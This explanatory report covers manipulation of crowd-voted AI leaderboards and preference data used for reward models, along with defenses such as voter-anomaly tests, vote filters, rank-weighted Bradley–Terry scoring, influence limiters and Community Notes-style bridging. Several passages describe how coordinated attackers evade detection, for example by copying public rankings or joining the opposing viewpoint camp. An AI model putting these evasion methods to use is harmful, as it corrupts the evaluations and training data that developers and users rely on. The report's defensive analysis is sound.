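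Among 100,000 typical users with ten votes each, the test would flag about 640 by chance. It would flag people with different needs much more often. For example, someone who writes in Hungarian and honestly prefers the less popular model half the time would have a 38% chance of being flagged. The test assumes that honest people have similar preferences, so it is poorly suited to a developer who wants varied raters.

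The detection method caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model was absent. Attackers could avoid it by following the public ranking in those comparisons. To counter this, the researchers proposed publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copied them would make unusual choices. Adding more noise to the scores caught more attackers but also put more models in the wrong place in the public ranking.

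### Filters that attackers can work around

Min and colleagues tested three defenses against their own attacks. One suspends accounts that keep casting the same kind of vote. Their simplest attackers skipped every comparison without the target model, so the site could look for 100 skips in a row and then ignore the account's next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the attackers' gain, but attackers can evade this defense by voting at random in comparisons without the target model.

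The test for unusual voters also worked against the stronger attack, in which people rig votes between other models too, until the attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. A version of the attack that used only public scores was hard to detect even without these normal votes.

The last defense discards surprising votes, regardless of who cast them. If past scores give A more than a 70% chance of beating B, the site throws out any vote for B. The two strongest attacks still gained six and seven places under this rule, compared with nine or ten when the threshold was 90%.

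Discarding surprising votes also removes honest ones, a harm that the rank gains don't measure. If B honestly wins 25% of its comparisons with A, the filter removes all of those wins and leaves A with a perfect record against B. And if A's high score came from lucky early votes, the filter removes the votes that would have corrected it. The effect is much like herding, except that it comes from the site's filter and not from voters seeing the tally. It would be especially harmful for a reward model, which learns from the size of a majority.

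Fleisig and colleagues suggest watching for accounts whose votes always help the same model, requiring verified logins, and stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. They didn't test these ideas, and they accept that a group could still hide by sharing out its dishonest votes or mixing them with honest ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* similarly concludes that defenses can make an attack more expensive but can't rule it out, because a rich enough attacker could hire many real people.

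### Giving strong models' wins more weight

A site can instead change how it counts votes, so that it doesn't need to identify anyone. Fleisig and colleagues tried this against groups that add extra models to help a favorite. Their method first ranks the models by head-to-head wins, and then gives each win by the model in place r this weight:

weight = (1 − β) + β / r

When β is 0, every win counts equally and the result is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When β is 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1, a win by the second as 0.63 and a win by the tenth as 0.33. Beating a lot of weak newcomers then helps a middling model less. The table shows how different values of β changed the gains from the earlier attack with up to ten copies of a helpful model:

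| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Match with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer a β of 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average. A β of 0.5 lowers both and stays closer to the original ranking, so it may be better for a site concerned with ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. Even without an attack, about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap order at 0.75, compared with about 19 at 0.5. The researchers chose these settings using the same data on which they measured the gains, and they haven't tested the method against false votes or selected prompts.

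The new scores also no longer describe how often people prefer one model to another. If the top model beats the tenth in 60 of 100 comparisons, the weights turn 60 wins against 40 into 60 against 13, as if it had won 82% of them. This is tolerable in a ranking, because readers mostly look at the order, but a developer shouldn't train a reward model on votes with these weights.

### Limiting each group of prompts and each account

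Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups and giving every group the same weight, to stop people from boosting a model by flooding a site with prompts that suit it. In the earlier example, model A won 70% of Hungarian comparisons with B and 45% of the others, and extra Hungarian prompts raised its overall share from 46% to 51%. If Hungarian and other prompts each count for half, A's share is 57.5% however many prompts anyone adds, so A beats B even without manipulation. A site could instead fix Hungarian's weight at its normal 5%, which would keep A at 46%.

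Either way, somebody has to decide which groups matter and how much. Equal weights also make false votes in small groups more powerful. If only 20 honest votes determine half of a model's score, a few dishonest ones can change it a lot. The researchers sketched a smoother alternative, in which each additional similar prompt would have less effect and the site wouldn't have to draw boundaries between groups, but they didn't test it.

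A simpler defence is to limit how many votes count from each account. In the earlier example of a medicine, adding 200 false votes to 200 honest labels raised support for recommending it from 40% to 70%. If the false votes come from ten accounts and the developer counts at most two votes per account on the subject, only 20 false votes remain and support is 45%. If the group spreads its votes evenly across 200 accounts, all 200 still count.

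Resnick and Sami addressed the problem of cheap accounts in *The Influence Limiter* (2007), which they designed for recommender systems. Each account has a reputation, R, that starts close to zero and determines how far it can move a forecast:

new forecast = (1 − R) × old forecast + R × the account's forecast

(If R grows above 1, the formula uses 1.) Once the right answer is known, the account's reputation changes:

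change in R = R × (error of the old forecast − error of the account's forecast)

Suppose the system forecasts a 60% chance that answer A is better, and A is in fact better. An attacker with a reputation of 0.01 says the chance is zero, which lowers the forecast only to 59.4%. The old forecast's squared error was 0.4², or 0.16, and the attacker's was 1. The attacker's reputation therefore falls by 0.01 × (1 − 0.16), or 0.0084, to 0.0016.

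An account loses at least as much reputation as the harm it does to the forecasts, so an account that only does harm can't do more than its starting reputation allows. A thousand accounts can do at most a thousand times as much, and the platform can set the starting reputation to limit that total. Lowering it slows honest newcomers surprisingly little. If the old forecast is always 60% and an honest rater is always right, her reputation grows by 16% per item. She would need about 31 items to get from 0.01 to full influence, and about 78 if she started a thousand times lower, at 0.00001.

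This method requires the system to learn the right answers. A recommender can wait to see whether the customer likes the film, but a developer collecting preference data would need trusted labels, and only the items with those labels would affect raters' reputations. An attacker could build a reputation on arithmetic questions and then use it to influence the results on unchecked questions about a medicine. Giving raters a separate reputation for each subject would help, as would keeping secret which items the developer will check. On questions of taste, the method would reward raters for agreeing with the trusted labelers, so it would also reduce the influence of people with honest but unusual tastes.

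### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, on the social network X, requires neither trusted answers nor a list of suspects. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system looks for notes that people like even though they usually disagree with one another. Its core formula predicts each rating:

predicted rating = m + a + b + f × g

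m is a constant for the whole system, a is how generous the rater usually is, and b is how helpful the note is to people of all viewpoints. f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The system estimates all five values from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. If the rater and note are on the same side of the scale, f × g is positive and accounts for some of the approval. X shows a note only if b reaches a threshold, which was 0.40 in the original version. The fitting procedure also penalizes large values of b more than large values of g, so it tends to attribute one-sided support to viewpoint rather than to helpfulness.

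For preference labels, a developer could replace the note with a pair of answers, A and B, and predict the chance that a rater chooses A. Suppose m is 0.5, a is zero, and raters fall into two camps, the first with f = 1 and the second with f = −1. If 90% of the first camp and 30% of the second choose A, then b is 0.1 and g is 0.3, ignoring the penalties. The predicted chance of choosing A is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9 for the first camp and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3 for the second.

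If the friendlier camp has 900 voters and the other has 100, A gets 84% of the votes, a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.66. The formula still gives b = 0.1, which corresponds to 60% support and a gap of 0.41. A coordinated group therefore gains little by adding votes to the side that already agrees with it.

It gains more by joining the other side. Suppose each camp has 100 voters and a group controls another 100 accounts, all of which vote for A:

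| Where the accounts appear to belong | Support in the two camps | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| No added accounts | 90% and 30% | 0.10 |
| Friendlier camp | 95% and 30% | 0.125 |
| Opposing camp | 90% and 65% | 0.275 |

To get into the opposing camp, the accounts must first vote like its members on other pairs. That takes time, but those votes look honest, so a filter is unlikely to remove them. Coordinated accounts can also block an answer. If 90% of each camp likes A, b is 0.4. If 100 hostile accounts join one camp and vote against A, support in that camp falls to 45% and b falls to 0.175.

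The scale may also measure a disagreement that has nothing to do with the manipulation. If political views explain most of the differences between raters, the system will look for agreement between left and right. A company could then appear to have broad support for its medicine by hiring both left-wing and right-wing voters to praise it, and none of them would have to fake their politics. Using more than one scale would require more votes from each person, and one or two votes are too few to place someone even on a single scale. Community Notes is cautious, and as a result it leaves many proposed notes unpublished, including some that readers would have found useful.

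In 2025, a team from X and several universities proposed applying the idea to training, by rewarding AI models for writing notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. For general chatbots, a developer could train a reward model on b instead of the raw share of votes. This would suit tasks where broad acceptance is the aim, such as summarizing a political dispute. It would suit poetry less well, because a poem that 90% of one camp loves and 30% of the other likes would rank below one that 65% of both find acceptable. To test whether using b limits manipulation, researchers would need to train a reward model on each kind of score, add coordinated votes from accounts with believable histories, and compare how far each model's scores move on new answers.
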